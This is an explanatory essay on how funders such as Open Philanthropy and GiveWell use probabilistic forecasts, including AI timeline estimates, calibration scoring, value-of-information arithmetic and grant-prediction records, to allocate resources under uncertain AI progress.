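# Forecasting tools for funders and other resource allocators facing uncertain AI progress

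## How a forecast can change a funding decision, and what would show that it helped

Forecasting here means assigning a numerical probability to a clearly described future event and later checking it against what happened. Its users include allocators, the people and organisations that must divide limited resources before they know how fast artificial intelligence will advance. Allocators may be foundations that fund AI safety research, individual donors, government agencies, or companies that order chips and electricity for data centres. Some attach predictions to their own grants. Others consult expert panels, or use models that turn a guess about when advanced AI will arrive into a yearly budget. A few have recently tried AI systems that produce the probabilities themselves.

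Funders and other resource allocators make decisions that depend on their AI timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A foundation must decide how much to spend now and what to spend it on. Money left in an endowment earns a return, and later spending can draw on later knowledge, but a grant that arrives after the events it was supposed to influence achieves very little. Timelines also affect what to fund, because a doctoral programme takes years to produce a researcher, while a security audit of today's models is useful within months or not at all. A company or an electricity supplier must decide how much capacity to build, and must order it years before anyone knows the demand.

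On the page of its former Forecasting Fund, Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, describes three benefits of explicit probabilities. They remove doubt about whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, make accuracy measurable, and can improve decisions over time. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often predict the results of their grants to test their judgement. The first two benefits are hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim, and it is much harder to test than the accuracy of the forecasts.

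### How far apart the forecasts are

The newest forecasts of AI progress lie decades apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, had a median forecast of mid-2028 for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By November the group expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, would arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from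 April and May in which the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median for superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance.

Some of the distance comes from definitions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, with answers from December 2024. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56 years between the answers look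 mostly like an effect of the wording, though the survey's organisers do not claim to understand the gap.

Still, definitions cannot explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues describe their white-collar milestone as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The panel's AGI only has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Apart from the cost limit and a requirement that the system be on sale, that looks like the easier target, yet the panel puts it much later. The November forecast does assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had explained in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates hold only if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. An allocator who expects regulation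 should correct for that.

The rest is disagreement about evidence. The November forecast relies on a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead uses records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolation from benchmarks would suggest tasks more than thirty times as long. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect, since METR's plausible range for the acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 times and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

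Allocators also have to plan around forecasts that change quickly. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project's members inferred from METR's report in November. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, reports that Lifland's own median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Recent forecasts that missed mostly predicted progress that was too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some forecasting experts resist moving every date earlier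 in response, because AI capabilities rise and fall together and many misses may therefore reflect a single large error.

### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasters can be measured on two separate qualities, calibration and resolution. Suppose a funder asks sixty yes-or-no questions about AI, each about whether an event will happen, and eighteen of the events do. One forecaster gives every event a 30% chance. Another gives 60% to twenty of the events, twelve of which happen, and 15% to the other forty, six of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the events to which they gave a certain probability happened that often. But the funder can't learn from the first forecaster which events to expect. The second sorted them into more and less likely ones, and so has better resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't.

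The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Over the sixty questions, the constant 30% scores 0.21 and the sorted answers score 0.165. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has reported a rescaled version, the Brier Index, on ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50% on the new scale equals always answering 50%, that 100% equals perfect foresight, and that the rescaling does not change the rankings.

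Forecasts usually lose resolution as events get further away, but good forecasters lose it more slowly. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters told apart events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Even 300 days is short for a foundation with a ten-year budget. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people can't practise on questions that take many years to resolve, and that habits which win short tournaments, such as assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think", may mislead over longer spans.

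Sempere, a forecaster, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who says 0% every year will have the better record for decades. To extend his example, suppose the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year. The forecaster who said 2% ends with an average Brier score of 0.0196, only slightly better than the 0.0200 of the one who said 0%. An allocator who cares mainly about rare disasters would learn almost nothing from comparing those scores, even though only the 2% forecast gave any reason to prepare.

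### The chance of success and the effect of a grant

Most forecasting questions are about whether something will happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens, such as the probability that a laboratory will publish a usable safety test within two years given that a foundation funds it. A causal forecast compares the probability if the foundation funds the laboratory with the probability if it does not.

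Suppose the laboratory has an 80% chance of success with the grant and 70% without it, because it is well known and other donors would probably step in. An obscure team has a 30% chance with the grant and 5% without. A funder who ranks proposals by their chance of success picks the laboratory and raises its chance by 10 percentage points, when the same choice for the obscure team would have raised its chance by 25. If the two results are equally valuable and the grants cost the same, the funder chose wrongly even though the conditional forecasts were accurate.

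*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, because some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. The forecaster answered 7%. That is the chance given that the project exists, so a donor can't tell from it how much the project contributes. The project adds one percentage point if colds had a 6% chance of halving without it, but nearly seven if they had almost no chance.

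A subtler problem is that an outcome can be more likely given a decision even if the decision doesn't cause it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking in 2025 whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely given a Democratic victory in 2026. It may well be, because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and could then persist, but this doesn't tell a voter what effect voting for them would have. The same problem arises with grants. Funders choose applicants who already look promising, so a gap in success between funded and rejected projects partly reflects the funder's selection. Learning that a careful funder approved a project should therefore raise one's estimate of its chance of success, even if the money makes no difference.

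Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a partial remedy in comments to Astral Codex Ten. They would condition the forecast on everything else that matters and vary only the decision. Ten yes-or-no background variables make 1,024 combinations, which would be impractical for a person to forecast but would cost little with an AI forecaster. This works only if the list includes whatever drives both the decision and the outcome, and no study has yet shown how well the method works. The Institute is testing it on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. A foundation sees only what happens after the decision it actually makes. When the project ends, it can score the forecast conditional on that decision, but it can never directly score the causal forecast of how much difference the decision made. To estimate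 that difference, it would need many similar proposals and, ideally, a lottery to decide which borderline ones to fund.

### What a forecast is worth

Even a sound causal forecast is valuable to an allocator only if it might change a choice. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing with a piece of information rather than without it. For example, a funder can pay for either programme A, which does well if AI progress is fast, or programme B, which does better if progress is slow. The payoffs of both are measured in a common unit of good done.

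| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 |
| Programme B | 4 | 6 |

If p is the probability of fast progress, programme A has an expected payoff of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and programme B has one of 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p. At p = 0.3, the expected payoff is 4.4 for A and 5.4 for B, so the funder picks B. The two are equal at p = 0.4, and above that the funder should pick A.

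Now let V(p) be the payoff of the better programme at each p, the larger of 2 + 8p and 6 − 2p. Then

value of information = average of V(p) over the forecasts that might arrive − V(0.3).

With perfect foresight, the funder would choose A in the fast world and B in the slow one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. That is 1.8 more than the 5.4 expected without a forecast, so perfect information is worth 1.8, and no forecast about the speed of progress can be worth more than that here.

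Suppose a new report moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.35. The funder now expects 5.3 from B and 4.8 from A, and still picks B. The report may well be right, but it has no value for this decision because it doesn't change the choice. Now suppose a forecaster will answer 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.15 with probability 2/3, which averages to the funder's initial 0.30. At 0.15 the funder stays with B. At 0.6 the funder switches to A and expects 6.8 instead of 4.8, a gain of 2. The expected gain is one third of 2, or about 0.67, so the funder should be willing to pay up to that much, in the same units, before hearing the answer.

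This assumes the forecaster is well calibrated. If fast progress follows only 35% of the time after a forecast of 0.6, switching to A loses half a unit on average, and the funder would have done better to ignore the forecast. The sharp threshold is also a simplification. If the funder can split the budget and each programme has diminishing returns, even a small change in probability justifies moving a little money. The gain from doing so shrinks roughly with the square of that change, so small updates have some value, but very little.

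Forecasts are also worth less to a funder who has a good hedge. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. If the funder could also choose a programme C that yields 7 in either world, perfect information would be worth only 0.9, half as much as before, because the funder would leave C only for A in the fast world. The forecaster who answers either 0.6 or 0.15 would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose C in both cases.

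Sempere complains that AI forecasting has mostly ignored this arithmetic. He finds forecasts most useful when someone commissions them for a particular decision. As a counterexample, he cites the opening questions of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked about the number of research preprints on language processing and the price of graphics chips. It is hard to name a grant decision that either forecast would change. He would rather ask whether a given safety research agenda will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own AI safety grants, though he admits that such questions may be harder to pose and score well.

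### Four levels of evidence

A claim that forecasting helped an allocator can mean several things, and each needs its own proof.

1. The forecast was accurate. Scores on resolved questions show this, provided someone compares them with a cheap alternative such as the historical frequency.
2. The allocator used it. A memo or a spreadsheet in which the number enters the reasoning would show it; a download count would not.
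3. It changed the choice. For this one has to know what the allocator would have done otherwise, for example from a provisional decision written down before the forecast arrived.
4. The changed choice had better results than the one it replaced.

Advocates tend to have plenty of evidence of accuracy, because tournaments generate it automatically, but a more accurate forecaster isn't always more useful to a funder. Suppose two more well-calibrated forecasters advise the funder who must choose between A and B. The first answers 0.375 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The second answers 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 with probability 0.8. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1875 and 0.20, so a tournament would rank the first higher. But neither of the first forecaster's answers reaches the funder's threshold of 0.4, so that forecaster is worth nothing to the funder. The second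 is worth 0.2, because A beats B by 1 when the answer is 0.5. The rankings differ because accuracy is averaged over all possible errors, including those too far from 0.4 to matter to the funder.

An allocator may not read a forecast in time, or believe it, even if the forecaster has a good Brier score. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts, now that AI systems are making accurate ones easier to get. A funder may also accurately cite a forecast in support of a grant it had already decided to make, in which case the forecast was used but didn't change the decision.

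A decision changed by a forecast can also be wrong. The funder who preferred the famous laboratory to the obscure team relied on accurate forecasts of the wrong thing. A forecast can also help even if it scores badly. Sempere describes a case in which a high risk estimate prompts people to act, the danger passes, and the estimate then looks like a false alarm.

Better results are by far the hardest to show, partly because luck affects them so much. When the funder switches to A on an answer of 0.6, progress still turns out slow 40% of the time, and A then yields 2 where B would have yielded 6, so even ideal advice looks wrong in hindsight that often. With these values, the funder would need about 24 changed decisions, or about 72 decisions in all, before the average gain was two standard errors above zero. This assumes that the funder can see what the rejected programme would have achieved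 and that the decisions are independent. If all 72 grants depend on whether AI progress is fast over the same few years, they are closer to a single bet.

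## Open Philanthropy and GiveWell: funders that forecast the results of their own grants

A large funder could make seventy-two decisions. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had attached 2,850 predictions to grants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly to global health programmes, made 660 between 2021 and 2023. Both have scored some of their predictions and published the scores, so outsiders can check how well grantmakers foresee the results of their own grants.

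Both funders had begun forecasting the results of their grants by 2016. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) reported that staff had recently begun to put probabilities on grant outcomes, but had made little effort to make the predictions measurable. Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on forecasting, had reviewed the research on what improves judgement. He found good support for the idea that people can learn calibration in a few hours of practice, and thought it plausible that resolution depends more on knowing the subject. If so, grantmakers should be good at both calibration and resolution, since they usually know their subjects.

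### Open Philanthropy's procedure

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how the system worked by then. An investigator who wants to recommend a grant writes up the case for it, along with any doubts. One optional section is a table of predictions, with a tip to look through the write-up for expectations or worries that could be turned into predictions. Each row has a probability, a statement, a date, and empty cells for a later score and comments. Once the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the old predictions while finding out how the work went. Otherwise, the investigator scores them as true, false or not assessed after they fall due.

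Most write-ups had three to eight predictions. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A third investigator gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

Investigators and their teams see their results on a calibration dashboard. It sorts their predictions into ten bins by stated probability and plots how often the events in each bin happened. A bar around each point shows a 90% credible interval, which is wide for someone with few scored predictions. If the bar crosses the line of perfect calibration, the investigator has no strong reason to think their predictions in that bin are miscalibrated.

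### The 2022 review

Of the 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false and marked another 115 as not assessed, because the wording was vague, the answer would have taken too long to find, or the prediction depended on a condition that never came about. The remaining 487 were overdue. Prieto published the counts for each bin:

| Stated probability | Scored predictions | Share that came true |
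|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

The clearest failure is in the last row, where only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but the 90% interval by the review's own method runs from about 35% to 83%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Prieto called the organisation reasonably well calibrated otherwise. A reader of Open Philanthropy's copy of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that several other bins also looked overconfident, with unlikely events happening slightly more often than forecast and likely ones slightly less often. Prieto then ran three checks and found signs of overconfidence in all of them. The strongest evidence came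 from fitting a straight line through the ten points. Theslope would be 1 under perfect calibration, and its 95% interval ran from 0.77 to just under 1. Mild overconfidence across the whole range therefore seems more likely than a problem confined to the top bin.

The mean Brier score was 0.217, against 0.250 for answering 50% every time. In slides from the same month, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits the score into three parts:

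mean Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The letter b is the share of predicted events that happened, about 51% here, and b(1 − b) is the score of a forecaster who knows that share and gives it as the answer to every question. Resolution is the improvement on that score. Perfect calibration would have improved the staff's score by only 0.004. Their resolution was 15% of the theoretical maximum of 0.250.

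A more intuitive measure is how often the staff gave a higher probability to a predicted event that happened than to one that didn't. Based on the counts in the table, they did so in about 71% of such pairs, counting two events in the same bin as half a success, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Forecasts in the middle of the table are little help in choosing between grants. Nearly half of the scored predictions had probabilities between 50% and 80%, and within that range, events with higher stated probabilities happened only slightly more often. A grantmaker who picks a project with a stated 75% chance of reaching its milestone over one with a 55% chance expects a 20-point better chance of success, but on this record the difference is about 5 points. The counts are small, so the true difference could be anything from zero to about 18 points. The forecasts were more useful at the low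 end, where events with a stated chance of 20% or less happened only 17% of the time.

Even this overstates how useful the scores are for ranking grants, because the predicted milestones differ greatly in importance. Prieto points out in the slides that an event's probability has nothing to do with how much it matters. The Brier score weights a prediction about hiring a communications officer the same as one about farm reforms affecting 20 million hens.

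Resolution was low even though grantmakers know their subjects. Prieto passes on Muehlhauser's guess that reflection and training are enough for calibration, whereas resolution requires gathering information about the particular question. Grantmakers had spent only seconds or minutes on most of these forecasts. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 and the Metaculus community 0.150, but Prieto warns that their questions were different and that those scores include later updates to the forecasts. He was unsure whether better scores would justify the extra time investigators would have to spend. AI forecasters may make the additional research take much less effort.

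Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as short ones, but this is weak evidence about questions that a funder cannot choose, such as when AI will reach some level of capability. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and the investigators chose what to predict. Prieto suspects that they made long-range forecasts mainly when the event was fairly predictable. According to the slides, the staff also did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improvement was the first reason Open Philanthropy listed for making predictions.

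### GiveWell's record

GiveWell had followed up individual predictions for years before it looked at them together. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 of the 660 forecasts that had resolved. As in Open Philanthropy's calibration chart, events that the researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they had forecast, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. In the 10–20% bin, the average forecast was 17% and a quarter of the events happened. GiveWell calls its score reasonable but gives no Brier score, so its resolution can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's.

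The researchers learned more from the questions they could not resolve. In January 2022 GiveWell made a grant to a water chlorination programme, Dispensers for Safe Water. It predicted a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate would be that the programme was six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, or more. By then GiveWell did not have enough new data and had not updated the estimate, so it could not resolve the prediction. This happened with other forecasts too, partly because the work GiveWell funds took longer than planned. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees are often too optimistic about timelines.

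Such delays probably also distort the score, because forecasts about late projects tend to stay unresolved, so the 198 may overrepresent grants that ran on schedule. The funder's own later opinion settles the chlorination question, as it does Open Philanthropy's predictions about renewal, so a correct forecast may only mean that the researchers did not change their minds.

GiveWell opened some of its grant questions to outsiders on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for the most insightful comments. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that three researchers judged each comment on clarity, reasoning and impact without seeing who wrote it. GiveWell was pleased that commenters brought kinds of information it had not seen before. The prizes were for arguments rather than accuracy, and a funder may find arguments easiest to use.

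### Did the predictions improve the grants?

At Open Philanthropy, the person who writes a prediction normally also scores it, because they are the one in touch with the grantee. Prieto admits that investigators may, perhaps without noticing, pick easy events or score ambiguous ones in their own favor. He told the workshop that he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Having outsiders write and score the questions would help, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy was trying out outside question writers. But much of the information about grants is confidential, outsiders lack context, and grantees might resent repeated requests for answers.

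The scored predictions are not a random sample either. Most of the overdue ones belong to active grants that may be renewed, and these could easily differ from the rest. Still, the 487 overdue predictions would need an average Brier score of about 0.30 to raise the overall mean to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Missing scores are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage over chance, but they could well change the calibration figures. Prieto also calls all his analyses exploratory because he formed the hypotheses after looking at the data.

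These records have a bigger limitation as a guide to making better grants. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that grantmaking relies on judgements about what will happen with a grant and what will happen without it. Investigators put only the first kind in the table, so even a perfect score would not show how well they predict the difference a grant makes.

The predictions also come late in the process, in an optional part of a write-up that already recommends the grant. When a forum reader asked how they affect grant decisions, Prieto deferred to the decision-makers and guessed that predictions are "just one piece of evidence they look at". Some of his colleagues saw little value in writing them because they seemed disconnected from decisions, and he wondered whether investigators should spend more of their forecasting time on broad strategic questions. Neither funder has published a comparison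 of grants made with and without predictions. Open Philanthropy could have run one with fairly little effort by randomly choosing which write-ups had to include the table, though it would also have needed an independent measure of how well the grants turned out.

Neither funder seems to have published a second scoring of its forecasts. Coefficient Giving, which has since closed its Forecasting Fund, has released no newer figures for its own grantmakers, and the annual analysis that GiveWell promised in 2024 has not appeared. GiveWell has instead put effort into "lookbacks", which *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes as reviews that compare a grant with the original expectations, typically two or three years later. Twelve days after publishing the first ones, GiveWell found an error in its impact estimates for one grantee and corrected the page. By June 2026, GiveWell had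 four lookbacks to discuss in its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, including one on the chlorination programme.

Lookbacks are closer to what a donor wants to know, because they estimate what a programme achieved, not just whether it met a milestone. But GiveWell chooses which grants to review, and it compares each grant's results with its own earlier estimate, not with what the next-best grant would have achieved.

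### Buying forecasts about a shock: US health aid in 2025

Early in 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, cancelled most of its awards and began to dissolve USAID, the agency that managed them. The cuts, whose final size was unknown, might soon open up much better uses for GiveWell's money. GiveWell had to decide how much to prepare before it knew whether they would. An AI funder could face the same kind of problem.

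GiveWell (2025) collected forecasts in March and early April from 11 outside experts, its own staff, Metaculus users and a language model that had read notes from its conversations. Together with Open Philanthropy it also hired Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells the work of superforecasters, for $144,000. Good Judgment contracted 25 of them to answer six questions. The main one was about US global health funding in the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. These were the forecasts of actual spending, as a percentage of the 2024 level:

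| Forecasters | Forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts (9 answered) | 52% | 20–85%, lowest to highest |
| Superforecasters | 52% | 18–73%, rough 80% interval |
| GiveWell staff (7 answered) | 36% | 10–80%, lowest to highest |
| Metaculus users (4 answered) | 71% | 63–91%, middle half |
| Language model | 68% | none given |

GiveWell calculated the superforecasters' 52% by multiplying two of their median forecasts. In Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), they forecast that Congress would provide 65% of the 2024 amount. In a separate survey, they forecast that 80% of the money provided would be spent.

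The first part now has an answer. Good Judgment had chosen data from KFF, a health policy research organisation, to settle the question, and KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* puts funding for 2026 at $11.3 billion. Congress therefore provided about 91% of the 2024 figure of $12.37 billion, which is almost exactly the superforecasters' 90th percentile. Their median was 26 percentage points too low, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. However, they had given a 40% probability to the range from 70 to 100%, more than to any other range, and a single result near the edge of a distribution does not show that the distribution was wrong. They had also noted that Congress often provides more than a president requests, and it did so again. The Global Health Council reports that the main account, at the State Department, received $9.4 billion, $5.6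 billion more than the president requested.

GiveWell most wanted to know about actual spending, which can fall short of KFF's figures because they are based on what Congress provides, and the administration can delay or withhold money. In a conversation recorded in December 2025, GiveWell's research director called the cuts so far "relatively limited" in most life-saving prevention programmes, though much deeper in areas such as family planning (GiveWell, 2025). She expected global health aid to end up at 50 to 100% of past levels.

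In GiveWell's *Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding* (June 2025), the researcher Alex Cohen explained how he used the forecasts to estimate a funding gap. The world was spending about $60 billion a year on global health, and he expected that to fall by roughly a third. About $6 billion of the total went to programmes at least twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's minimum for a grant. He guessed that this part would shrink by 25%, leaving $1–2 billion of excellent opportunities unfunded each year, several times GiveWell's whole budget. The purchased forecasts supported only part of this estimate. Halving the $12–15 billion from the United States accounts for about a third of the expected $20 billion fall. The rest would have to come from cuts by other donors, whom GiveWell had studied less.

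Taken at face value, the estimate supported doubling the minimum and saving money for better opportunities later. Cohen did not want to put the number into GiveWell's model because the gaps might be smaller, other governments might fill them, and disrupted programmes might not be ready to take the money. He leaned towards raising the minimum, but to less than double. He was more confident that GiveWell should hire more researchers and learn about HIV programmes, on which it had done little work because the United States had funded them so heavily.

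That caution looks right so far. By December, the research director doubted that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of opportunities above GiveWell's existing minimum would appear. If GiveWell had doubled the minimum in June, it would have turned down good grants to wait for funding gaps that mostly had not appeared.

GiveWell did respond to the cuts. By its own count, 25 of its 131 grants in 2025, about $53 million out of $418 million, went to urgent needs that the cuts had created. The ones its research director was proudest of included planning grants of a few hundred thousand dollars, which let organisations in six African countries prepare to hand out preventive malaria medicine before the rainy season, while nobody knew whether the American money would come. GiveWell learned of this need by talking to organisations it already funded. The planning grants were a good hedge because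 the preparation was useful whoever ended up paying for the campaigns.

It is hard to find a grant that the forecasts changed. When it published its contract with Good Judgment, GiveWell (2025) gave a 20% chance that the forecasts would lead to at least one different grant decision by March 2026. GiveWell's share of the price was $72,000, so at those odds the purchase would be worthwhile if a changed decision were worth more than $360,000, about a tenth of a percent of what GiveWell gives in a year. The superforecasters and the experts both answered 52% on US health spending. But the superforecasters expected the Global Fund, which pays for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, to raise 83% of the money it was asking for, while the experts expected 59%. If the forecasts changed a decision, this difference may have been why. GiveWell does not appear to have published how its 20% forecast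 resolved.

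## Reports and prize contests meant to change a large funder's view of AI

GiveWell's question about American health aid was mostly answered within a year, but Open Philanthropy's question about AI might take decades to settle. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety work, wanted to know when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world economy. It reviewed the track record of long-range forecasts, had a staff member build a model, and later offered prizes to outsiders who could change its mind.

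### Whether anyone can forecast ten years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years in advance and found that we can learn very little from the old ones. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess program or something far more capable. Precise forecasts could be hard to check too. For a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, two sources gave different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

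Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and few exercises allowed comparison with a simple method such as extending a trend, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Most exercises had no plan for checking the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. It was also rarely possible to tell which methods had helped. Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of old forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

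The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked political experts about events up to 25 years away. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. Tetlock had also written his questions much more carefully than Open Philanthropy's grant investigators, who wrote theirs quickly and often imprecisely. Muehlhauser therefore couldn't say whether long-range forecasting works. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making long-range forecasts to eventually learn from its own record, but it had to choose an AI strategy long before then.

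### The biological anchors report

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), which estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive. She defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view".

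Cotra explained the method in an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. It starts from the computing power of the human brain. Each synapse fires about once a second, and a firing counts as one to ten arithmetic operations, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much to run, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then estimated the computation needed to train such a model, using six comparisons that she called anchors:

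| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median for 2020, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while a person grows up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Trends in training cost, if the model gets feedback quickly | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | The same trends, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ |
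| Long horizon | The same trends, with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

She spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Finally, she estimated when somebody could afford the training, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

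The date depends heavily on how fast hardware, budgets and algorithms together increase effective computation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The short-horizon anchor is a hundred million times larger, or about 27 doublings. If effective computation doubled every year, developers would reach the anchor in about 27 years. If it doubled twice a year, they would need about 13.

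According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. She told Filan that people should have been very uncertain before her report and should still be after it.

### What the forecast did to the AI budget

Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority before Cotra started. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk until 2022, estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that this belief was an important reason for giving it such high priority.

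Cotra told Filan that the most important question for the budget was whether there was a convincing case for a chance in the "tens of percent" of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI relative to other existential risks, and more on existential risks relative to its other causes. It could also choose more specific projects, because it would probably already know which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, she would have expected priorities to change more, towards slow and broad projects such as working with high school students, with a lot less talk of AI.

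Cotra's report therefore had value as information before she wrote it, because the opposite finding would have redirected funding. Her finding supported Open Philanthropy's existing bet. The report may have made the grants more specific, and Cotra also wanted to persuade people outside the organisation, but it is hard to identify a grant that Open Philanthropy made because of it.

Critics have since argued that the report did influence funding, and for the worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that a median AI timeline of 30 years and a low estimate of the danger had effectively controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had sought funding from Open Philanthropy, and he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him to expect decisions based on roughly those views.

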